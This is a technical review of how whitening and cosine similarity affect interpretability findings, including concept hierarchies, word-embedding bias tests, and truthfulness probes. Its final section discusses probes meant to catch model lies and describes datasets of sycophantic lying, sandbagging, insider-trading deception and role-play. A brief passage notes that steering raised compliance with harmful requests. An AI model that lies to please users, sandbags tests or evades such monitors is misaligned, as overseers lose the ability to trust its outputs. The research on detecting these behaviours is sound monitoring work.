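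### Hierarchies and simplices

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to categories such as animal, mammal and bird. In theory, a category's vector has the same positive inner product with every token in the category and zero with all others. Making animal words more probable should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the animal vector should be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. It should also be perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector, which represents what "mammal" adds to "animal". The vectors for sibling categories should form a simplex, such as a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on in higher dimensions.

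They tested these predictions on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma-2B, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero after whitening. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

Other researchers now build on this work, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says is often cited as seminal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that perpendicular concepts motivate an ideal of "lossless and safe" steering. These inferences fail if whitening makes related concepts perpendicular as well as unrelated ones.

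### Why meaningless categories pass

Critics raised this objection on the forum LessWrong in 2024, and again in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They applied the method to emotions, to five categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and to an unembedding matrix of random numbers. They reported the same perpendicular vectors and simplices each time, even for the opposites joy and sadness.

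Their argument is exact for small sets. Take n linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, with n no larger than d, and make them the columns of a matrix X. Their second-moment matrix, which is the covariance without subtracting the mean, is S = XXᵀ/n. The whitened inner products of all pairs are then the entries of

XᵀS⁺X = n Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X = nI

Here S⁺ is the inverse of S, or its pseudo-inverse if n is smaller than d. The last step works because Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X is the projection onto the row space of X. When the columns of X are independent, that space has all n dimensions, so the projection is the identity. The off-diagonal entries of nI are zero, so the whitened vectors are all perpendicular to each other, whatever they represent. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 before whitening and 0 after.

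Subtracting the mean before whitening n vectors gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which places the vectors at the corners of a regular simplex. If a researcher centered 1,000 concept directions in a model with a width of 4,096 and whitened them by their own covariance, the directions would form a regular simplex and be almost exactly perpendicular, but so would nearly any other 1,000 directions.

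The result for hierarchies follows from overlapping word lists. Suppose the whitened tokens are perpendicular to each other, each has length L, and each category's vector is the average of its tokens. A parent vector P with N tokens has P · P = L²/N. A child C that contains only some of those tokens also has C · P = L²/N, so P · (C − P) = 0. Park and colleagues concede this in an appendix, using an example with unrelated words. The child contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

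Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its tokens cannot all be perpendicular. But whitening still determines how similar they are on average. If all n whitened vectors have the same length, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

This average is zero when n equals d, and no set of n vectors in d dimensions can have a lower one. For Gemma-2B, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.022, the same as for random directions. The formula covers only the average, so a pair such as joy and sadness could still have a high cosine.

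A simplex is even weaker evidence. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and up to 2,049 points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex unless they fit in a flat space of lower dimension than the simplex would need. Training may also produce simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which a classifier's categories move to the corners of a simplex during training. To show that something similar happens here, researchers would have to find that each category's tokens cluster at its corner.

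### What survives of the original claim

Park, first author on both papers, replied on LessWrong that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a whitened cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the typical chance value, so these opposites are not perpendicular. A positive cosine makes sense if both categories share a component for emotion, although the critics had expected a negative one.

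Park also pointed to new controls in the revised paper. In one, replacing each parent with a random category moved the cosines far from zero. Park and colleagues conclude that the original result is not merely a product of high dimensions. But ordinary high-dimensional geometry would produce the same outcome, so this control could hardly have failed. If P and C are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between P and C − P is −0.71.

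A better control shuffled the token vectors among the words but kept the category lists. Parents and children were still perpendicular, which confirms that overlapping lists are enough to produce the pattern. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all in its parent's sample. The cosines for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero.

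This shows a real difference between meaningful and shuffled categories, but the difference may not be about hierarchy. Sampling noise alone would give the shuffled vectors a cosine of about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 when it has three times as many. Noise matters less for real categories because their words have something in common. Animal words, for example, share a component that can be detected in any 70% of them.

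The evidence for that shared component holds up despite the critique, because whitening cannot make words align with a vector estimated from other words. When Park and colleagues tested category vectors on the 30% of words they had left out when estimating them, those words scored close to the predicted value and random words scored near zero. With shuffled vectors, the left-out words scored near zero too. The earlier paper has similar evidence for all of its 27 concepts except the relation between a thing and its parts. For the other 26, each word pair tended to align with a direction estimated from the remaining pairs.

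Whether perpendicular directions encode the hierarchy is less clear. In a whitened space, the component that animals share and the component that distinguishes birds from mammals would be nearly perpendicular even if the model did not treat hierarchies specially. One could check this by comparing "animal" with a difference from elsewhere in WordNet, such as "hammer" minus "saw". If that cosine is just as close to zero, the hierarchical relation does not make the directions any more perpendicular. Park and colleagues found that the pattern disappears when the vectors are centred but not whitened, but both explanations predict this.

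Their steering results do not settle the question either. On average, adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final hidden state raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed those of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. But in any context, the change for a pair of words equals the inner product of the direction with the difference between their token vectors, so these results measure the same geometry again. The reptile–mammal change also had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so the odds for many individual pairs did change.

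The original method needs word pairs, so it does not cover most safety-relevant concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to specific token pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts.

### Keeping the variances but randomising the directions

Whitening depends on which directions have high variance and on how unequal the variances are. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, separated these two factors when they tested whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another. They whitened each language with the covariance of its own unembedding vectors, rotated one whitened space to fit the other, and undid the whitening in the target language. They then took the cosine between the result and the concept's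 actual direction in that language. As a control, they kept the variances in each covariance matrix but assigned them to random perpendicular directions.

Across 17 models and 4 language pairs, whitening with the real directions beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. Whitening with randomised directions beat it in 51.0%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.95). Both versions raised the average cosine by only about 0.001. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from the variances alone, but there was hardly any benefit to explain.

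Two features of the set-up could explain why whitening did not help. Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 to every variance as a regulariser. If token vectors have a length of about 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average variance is only about 0.0002, so adding 0.1 would make the variances almost equal and whitening would have little effect. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the concept directions come from hidden states or unembedding vectors. In Park's framework, token vectors must be multiplied by Σ^(−1/2) but hidden states by Σ^(1/2). If the directions came from hidden states, the test used the wrong transformation. The matched-spectrum control is a good idea, but this result is weak evidence against the causal inner product.

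### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

Acharya and colleagues also measured where concept directions lie relative to the principal directions of the unembedding vectors. They sorted the principal directions from highest to lowest variance and added up each concept direction's squared length along them. On average, the sum reached half of the total only after including principal directions that held 93% of the variance. For random directions, the figure was 76%. This figure is above 50% because a random direction spreads its length evenly across the principal directions, while the variance is concentrated in relatively few of them.

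They conclude that models store concepts mainly in low-variance directions. In 14 of the 17 models, concept directions did lean further toward these than random directions did. The two Llama 3.2 models showed essentially no difference, and OLMoE showed the reverse, with 62% for concept directions and 74% for random ones.

Subtraction could produce this result by itself. A difference of means cancels whatever the two words have in common, and if they share large components along high-variance directions, mostly low-variance components remain. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues used SAE decoder directions and probe weights, neither of which involves subtracting one word from another. They scored each direction so that zero means its squared length is distributed in proportion to the variance and a negative score means it leans towards low-variance directions:

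| Directions | Models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means | All 17 | −0.282 on average |
| SAE decoder directions | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.193 to −0.276 |
| Probe weights | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.167 |
| Probe weights | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.185 |
| Random directions | Nine Qwen models | −0.161 to −0.207 |

The last row shows that zero is the wrong baseline. In Qwen2.5-3B, random directions score −0.175, almost the same as the probes. In the paper's plots, nearly all the Gemma SAE directions fall below the range for random ones, so subtraction may not explain everything. But the remaining effect is much smaller than the scores suggest. The inverse covariance in a probe's ideal weights also favours low-variance directions.

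Differences between the unembedding vectors of concept pairs showed the opposite pattern, scoring between +0.046 and +0.103 in four models, compared with −0.071 to −0.124 for random pairs of tokens. Whitening the token vectors would therefore shrink the directions where these contrasts are strongest. Frequency may explain some of this, because a basic word and its derived form often differ in how common they are, and Acharya and colleagues did not match their pairs for frequency.

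### What dominant directions contain

Dominant directions can carry useful information in addition to token frequency. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from hidden states, using either the tenth of directions with the highest variance or the tenth with the lowest. Classifiers using the high-variance directions were 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate in six of eight models and slightly less accurate in the two Qwen2.5 models. Classifiers using all directions were 78% to 86% accurate, compared with at most 64% for either tenth, so the information is spread across many directions.

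*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) makes a stronger case for leaving large coordinates alone. The researchers set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on 57 subjects. In Qwen3-8B, removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject cut average accuracy from 73% to 22%. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell from 57% to 42%. Choosing the worst of thousands of coordinates on only 50 questions per subject exaggerates the damage, but is unlikely to explain the 51-point drop in Qwen3-8B.

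Several of Gemma's large coordinates seem to respond to subject matter. Coordinate 2106 was most active on biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and coordinate 1046 on numbers and mathematical symbols. Coordinate 1068 responded to "the", "is" and "to", which could be due to either their high frequency or their grammatical function, and Roh and colleagues did not separate the two.

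The highest-ranked coordinate, 334, responded to topic words such as "biology", but its value was 2,048 on the marker that begins the text and only 147 on "biology". Removing such a coordinate could reduce accuracy by disrupting an attention sink, even if the coordinate carried no information about biology. The accuracy drops therefore show that the model's accuracy depends on some large coordinates, but not that it depends on the topic information in them.

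Roh and colleagues also steered models by changing only the large coordinates. This beat steering with the whole vector in 34 of 57 subjects, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least that often about 9% of the time. On a test of whether steering could make models comply with harmful requests, the success rate rose from 84% to 92%.

A coordinate can be important to a model's performance and still distort cosine similarity, as BERT's outlier dimensions do. Whitening at least keeps the information in such coordinates. Deleting the leading components can remove it, so researchers should first check whether those components help predict the concept they are studying.

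### Controls for a whitened result

These problems suggest four controls:

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | Build categories of unrelated words, with the same sizes and word frequencies as the real ones | Any group of words would show the pattern |
| Shuffled labels | Keep the category lists and their overlaps, but reassign the vectors at random | Overlapping lists produce the pattern |
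| Matched spectrum | Keep the variances in Σ, but assign them to random directions | Any equally uneven rescaling would do |
| Held-out data | Use separate words or texts to estimate Σ, to find the concept directions and to test them | The method fits the vectors it is tested on |

The controls need to match word frequency. Otherwise, a category of familiar animals could stand out from random categories merely because its words are more common. Shuffling vectors only among tokens of similar frequency would test for this. Neither Park and colleagues nor their critics report such a test, so their comparisons do not isolate the effect of frequency.

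Researchers also need to compare a cosine near zero with one that should be high. They can split the word pairs for gender into two halves with no words in common, estimate a direction from each half, and compute the whitened cosine between the two directions. If it is 0.8, a cosine of 0.03 between the gender and language directions is informative. If it is only 0.05, the method would make almost any two concepts look independent.

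## Social-bias tests before and after whitening

Researchers also use cosine similarity to measure social bias, by checking whether the vectors for one group of people lie closer to pleasant words than those for another group. The standard method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair one idea with another.

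WEAT uses four word lists. Two are sets of target words, X and Y, such as European American and African American first names. The other two are sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant words ("love", "sunrise") and unpleasant ones ("filth", "poison"). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

The effect size compares the scores of the two target sets:

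d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

An effect size of 0.8 is large by convention, and the maximum is 2. A permutation test then pools the target words and splits them into two equal sets in many different ways. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a larger difference than the original one.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). Men's names were closer to career words, and women's names to family words (d = 1.81). All ten tests gave significant results in the expected direction.

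The effect size d can be large even when the differences in cosine are small, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. In GPT-2, the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of only 0.003, yet one race test gives a d of 1.24. A small p-value shows that random splits of the names rarely produce as large an effect as the real split, but it doesn't show that race explains the effect, because the two lists could also differ in word frequency.

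### Which distortions cancel

Much of the distortion in a single cosine cancels in WEAT. Adding the same number to every cosine does not change s, and multiplying every cosine by the same positive number does not change d. If a name has unusually high cosines with every attribute word, the excess cancels between the attribute sets A and B. Similarly, an attribute word's excess across all names cancels between the name sets X and Y.

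A distortion survives if it depends on the target and the attribute together. A shared offset can cause such a distortion when words differ in the length of their content vectors. Suppose every word has the same offset of length 10 and no two words are related in content. The content vectors have length 5 for words in X and A, and length 10 for words in Y and B. The cosines are then 0.80 for X and A, 0.63 for X and B, 0.63 for Y and A, and 0.50 for Y and B. Subtracting the cosine with B from the cosine with A gives scores of 0.17 for X and 0.13 for Y. If nothing else varies, d is 2, the largest possible bias, even though the words are unrelated in content.

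Word frequency can have a similar effect. Suppose each vector has length 1 and a component t along a frequency direction, with higher values for more common words. This adds t_w t_a to the cosine between w and a, and its contribution to the numerator of d is

(t̄_X − t̄_Y)(t̄_A − t̄_B)

where t̄ is the average for each set. The distortion is zero if either the two target sets or the two attribute sets match in frequency. If the targets differ by 0.3 and the attributes by 0.1, it is 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the scores, this alone would give an effect size of 0.6.

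### Gender bias in shuffled text

The clearest evidence that frequency affects bias scores comes from text without meaning, but the scores also vary with frequency in ordinary text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained GloVe and Word2Vec on English Wikipedia. They scored 222,144 words by s(w), with eight female words as A and eight male words as B. With GloVe, common words tended to have male scores and rare words female ones. With Word2Vec, the most common words also had male scores.

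Common words might score as more male because they really occur in more male contexts. To test this, models were also trained on five copies of Wikipedia with all the words shuffled at random, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys its contexts. The scores still became more male as frequency rose, with large average effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

Shuffling the text removes all information about the words except their frequency. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the different frequencies of the gendered words. In their corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. As with GloVe, the product formula places common words closer to the male words, which are more common, and rare words closer to the female words.

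However, the shuffled results may exaggerate how much frequency matters in real text. Valentini and colleagues measured each effect as the average score divided by the standard deviation, and shuffling removes the differences in meaning that would normally increase the standard deviation.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" from ordinary text until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. They scored each of about 4,400 words by its cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he".

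With GloVe, making "he" rare enough caused "war" and "battle" to score as more female than "hostess". This result is arguably defensible, because "war" then occurred near "she" far more often than near "he". But words with fewer than 10,000 occurrences moved the other way. "Lioness" scored as more male as "he" became rarer, which makes no sense under any definition of bias. With Word2Vec, the change affected mainly common words. Comparisons of "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor" showed similar patterns.

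In shuffled text, similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. A measure based on Euclidean distance also depended on frequency, as cosine did. They suggest choosing attribute sets with similar average frequencies, or copying sentences before training to balance those frequencies. Another option is to count co-occurrences directly. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues compared how often a word appears near female words with how often it appears near male words, adjusting for the frequency of each set. This score leaned slightly male throughout but had no clear relation to frequency.

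### Why name frequency matters for race tests

The names in race tests differ widely in frequency. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in several training corpora. In Wikipedia, the median count was 28,455 for white men's names and 1,566 for Black women's names. English also uses positive words more often than negative ones. If the WEAT lists follow both patterns, the product formula gives a positive result, which looks like bias against African Americans.

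The original test did not control for word frequency. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, reports that some African American names were too rare to use. The researchers dropped them and deleted the same number of European American names at random, leaving 32 of the original 50 in each list. This made the lists equally long, but the names in one could still be more frequent than those in the other.

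van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, show how this could mislead social scientists. They trained Word2Vec models on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and computed a race WEAT for each. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with local results on the Implicit Association Test. After they controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

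They conclude that name frequency explains all five of the correlations they studied. This conclusion is too strong for residential segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 both with standard controls and with name frequency, although only the first was significant. Name frequency also correlates closely with the Black share of the local population, so a regression cannot separate the two as well as shuffling can.

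The evidence from language models is mixed. In BERT, Wolfe and Caliskan found a rank correlation of 0.492 between the frequency of non-white names and their association with pleasantness. The correlation was −0.021 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and close to zero in GPT-2 with either list. BERT also keeps 62% of white men's names as single tokens but only 8% of Black women's, so its result could come from how it splits rare names. Outside cosine tests, Jeoung et al. (2023) found in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* that name frequency directly affects models' predictions.

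### Ten tests after whitening

Ono and colleagues tested how much correcting for anisotropy changes WEAT results. They ran the ten original tests on seven models: GloVe, Word2Vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa further trained with SimCSE, a method for making cosine reflect sentence similarity. For the last five, they averaged each word's final-layer hidden states over up to 20 sentences. They then repeated every test after ZCA whitening with a mean and covariance from WikiText-103.

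Of the 70 results, 48 kept their significance status, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The total number of significant results hardly changed, falling from 44 to 42, but the race tests lost almost half of theirs:

| Tests | Results | Significant before | Lost | Gained | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, instruments and weapons | 14 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Race | 21 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
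| Gender | 21 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Mental and physical disease | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Age | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Some race effects fell sharply after whitening. In the test with 32 names a side, the effect went from 0.55 to −0.30 in BERT and from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe. RoBERTa lost none of its race effects, and all three grew in its SimCSE version.

The eight losses are not all independent. Two of the race tests use the same names and should differ only in their lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, but their effect sizes are identical in GloVe (1.32 before whitening and 0.81 after) and in Word2Vec (1.31 and 0.78). Ono and colleagues may have used the same word lists in both tests. Counting the two tests as one leaves ten losses in all, six of them on race tests.

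Comparing only whether results are significant also misses some of the largest changes. GPT-2's effect for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05, which Ono and colleagues count as an association that emerged. But their test is one-sided, and −0.87 would have been highly significant in the other direction. Before whitening, GPT-2's vectors placed weapons closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were, so whitening reversed the result. GPT-2's association of maths with men and arts with women also changed sign, from −0.58 to 0.69, but they count it as stable because neither figure was significant. Ono and colleagues report that 29 of the 70 results gained or lost significance, or moved by more than 0.5 while staying significant. Including large changes among results that were never significant raises the number to 35.

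### Are the whitened scores more accurate?

Ono and colleagues argue that they are, mainly because whitening brought cosine closer to human judgements of word similarity. In GPT-2, the rank correlation with ratings on WordSim-353, a set of word pairs, rose from 0.263 to 0.620. The models with the highest average cosines gained most, but whitening also made some models worse at comparing sentences:

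| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Results that changed status | Average change in d, ignoring sign | Word similarity (WordSim-353) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.686 to 0.661 | 0.707 to 0.684 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.477 to 0.586 | 0.560 to 0.599 |
| BERT with SimCSE | 0.386 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.718 to 0.734 | 0.840 to 0.786 |
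| RoBERTa with SimCSE | 0.475 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.536 to 0.532 | 0.845 to 0.811 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.560 to 0.658 | 0.633 to 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.446 to 0.559 | 0.650 to 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.263 to 0.620 | 0.428 to 0.596 |

The tests without social content give further support. Almost everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects, and instruments more pleasant than weapons, so a sound method should find both associations. After whitening, 13 of the 14 results showed the expected association, compared with 10 before. The exception is RoBERTa with SimCSE, where the effect for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15, so whitening seems to have removed a real association there.

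The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2, because its raw cosines barely tracked word similarity and associated weapons with pleasant words, and whitening fixed both problems. But whitening lowered Word2Vec's agreement with human ratings on two of three benchmarks, so there is little reason to believe that the three associations it removed were false. In any model, the word-similarity ratings are also only indirect evidence about the race tests, because those tests depend on the vectors of first names.

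The covariance used for whitening may also be unsuitable for these words. For the five Transformer models, Ono and colleagues estimated it from whole sentences, because such models rarely receive isolated words as input, but applied it to vectors for single words. If each sentence contributed one averaged vector, the covariance describes how sentences differ, and the whitened word vectors need not have equal variance in every direction. For GloVe and Word2Vec, they sampled the vocabulary without frequency weights, although Yokoi and colleagues got better results with such weights. They used a regulariser of 0.001 for every model and did not test other values.

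If whitening corrects an error caused by anisotropy, one might expect the most anisotropic models to change most. GPT-2 did, but RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had one change of status, while Word2Vec, with 0.059, had three. This is weaker evidence against whitening than it seems, because the average cosine mainly measures the shared offset, much of which cancels in WEAT. It is a poor measure of unequal variance, which does not cancel in the same way.

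More basically, no dataset lists the true bias of each word, as Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues point out. Some bias scores can still be checked against outside data. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender scores of 50 occupations in GloVe and the share of women working in them. Whitening should at least preserve that correlation, and should raise it in a model like GPT-2 if the raw scores are distorted. The ten tests do not include this check.

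It is also unclear whether frequency explains the drop in race effects after whitening. If a dominant direction encodes frequency, whitening would reduce race effects by shrinking the distortion from rare names. But the same direction could also encode real differences in how people write about the two groups, and whitening would shrink those too. Ono and colleagues did not match names by frequency, so their results show an effect of correcting anisotropy in general but do not isolate the role of frequency.

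Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations for GloVe and Word2Vec by training vectors on shuffled Wikipedia text, where the correct bias is known to be zero, and running the race tests before and after whitening. If the raw vectors show a bias and the whitened ones do not, whitening removes a false effect of frequency. Researchers could then repeat the tests on ordinary text, using names of matched frequency, to see how much of the race effect remains.

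## Comparing probes for truthfulness and deception

Probes for truthfulness are easier to check than measures of social bias, because researchers can train a probe on one set of labelled statements and count its mistakes on another. This lets them test whether probes with high cosine similarity work on each other's data.

The results bear on a dispute over whether language models have one general truth direction or several unrelated ones. If there is one, a single probe could monitor a model for every kind of lie, but if there are several, a probe trained on false statements about geography might miss a lie told to please a user.

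### One direction or several

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that larger models represent truth along a direction that carries over between statements with different topics and structures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on many datasets at once and took the probes' success on new tasks as evidence of a shared representation. But Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes often failed on tasks that required a different skill, and concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

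Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used cosines between probes to argue that models probably have several geometries of truth. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and trained a probe on each dataset to tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines transferred better (correlation 0.59). Azizian and colleagues reasoned that if probes for two tasks point in unrelated directions, the model must represent truth differently in each task.

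Even by the usual standard, a cosine just below 0.5 is far from orthogonal. Cosines between random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.017, so a cosine of 0.4 is about 24 standard deviations above zero. A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of them. This low overlap is weak evidence of separate truth concepts, because two sparse probes can use different coordinates and still give similar scores. When several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

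They also trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it did nearly as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. They took this as further evidence of orthogonality, because adding up the seven separate probes worked about equally well. But the result can also be read the opposite way, since it means that one direction can separate right from wrong answers in all seven tasks. Finding such a direction seems to require examples of every task, because probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh.

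Researchers still infer that directions are independent when the cosines between them are low. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of three benchmarks as the difference of means between right and wrong answers. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), the biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most cosines between these directions were below 0.17. They concluded that models use "geometrically independent subspaces" for different notions of a correct answer.

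Armstrong and colleagues' own transfer results fit this poorly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, but choosing biology answers with the ARC direction was 20.4 points more accurate than choosing them by the model's answer probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement. They attribute this to the small, noisy sets of 10 to 30 examples for each MMLU subject. The same noise would lower the biology direction's cosine with any other direction.

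### What a plain cosine misses

A probe's weights matter only in directions along which the hidden states vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) found that the hidden states they studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192.

Suppose two probes have identical weights along 100 directions and independent random weights of the same typical size along the other 8,092. Their expected cosine is 100/8,192, or 0.012, which is about one standard deviation above chance. But if hidden states vary only along those 100 directions, the two probes rank all statements in the same order. Because probes score hidden states, the Mahalanobis cosine between them uses the covariance of the hidden states, and in this case it equals 1.

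### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested how well each cosine predicts transfer. They collected true and false statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
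| Ethical | A correct judgement that an action is or isn't wrong |

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and maths questions, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert who prefers a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model abandons its first answer for the expert's. The honest examples use the same question and biography, but the expert's preferred answer is the one the model already gave.

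In the second set, called expectation-inverted, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so true statements count as lies. Three sets from earlier work cover insider trading, role-play, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

In the main experiments, Ying and colleagues averaged the layer 33 hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct over each response and trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

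Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round. One would expect this if the probe had partly learned literal truth, which its training labels reverse.

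Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer, and plain cosine explained 56%. Plain cosine was better at ranking the pairs than at predicting how much transfer occurred, but its squared rank correlation of 0.75 was still below the Mahalanobis cosine's 0.95. Its main fault is that it was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, where the probe transferred almost perfectly (0.99). A researcher who used those cosines to judge independence would have treated one working truth probe as several separate ones.

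In a follow-up paper in June 2026, Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with more layers, models and topics:

| Hidden states | Datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 20 | Truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | Truthfulness | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 65 | Truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.45 |
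| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Gender of writers or people described | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | General language benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The second row uses the same model and layer as the earlier experiment, but plain cosine explains 44% of the variance instead of 56%. The new test estimates the probes and the covariance on one half of each target dataset and measures transfer on the other half.

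### Shared and specific truth directions

A probe trained on one kind of data may fail to transfer to another even if a shared direction exists, because training on the first kind alone can miss it. Ying and colleagues therefore trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset, even for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

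They then looked for more directions of this kind by training a probe on all the data, projecting its direction out of the hidden states, and repeating the process on what remained. The first direction alone classified between 85% (logical truth) and 100% (insider trading) of examples correctly, and the next few also worked across all the datasets. After removing the shared directions, they trained new probes on each dataset separately. These were still accurate on their own data but mostly near chance on the other datasets.

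A second method, LEACE, removes all linear information about one type of truth from the hidden states. Afterwards, probes for the other types still worked on their own data, but each now transferred to only some types. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work for all types to those that work for just one.

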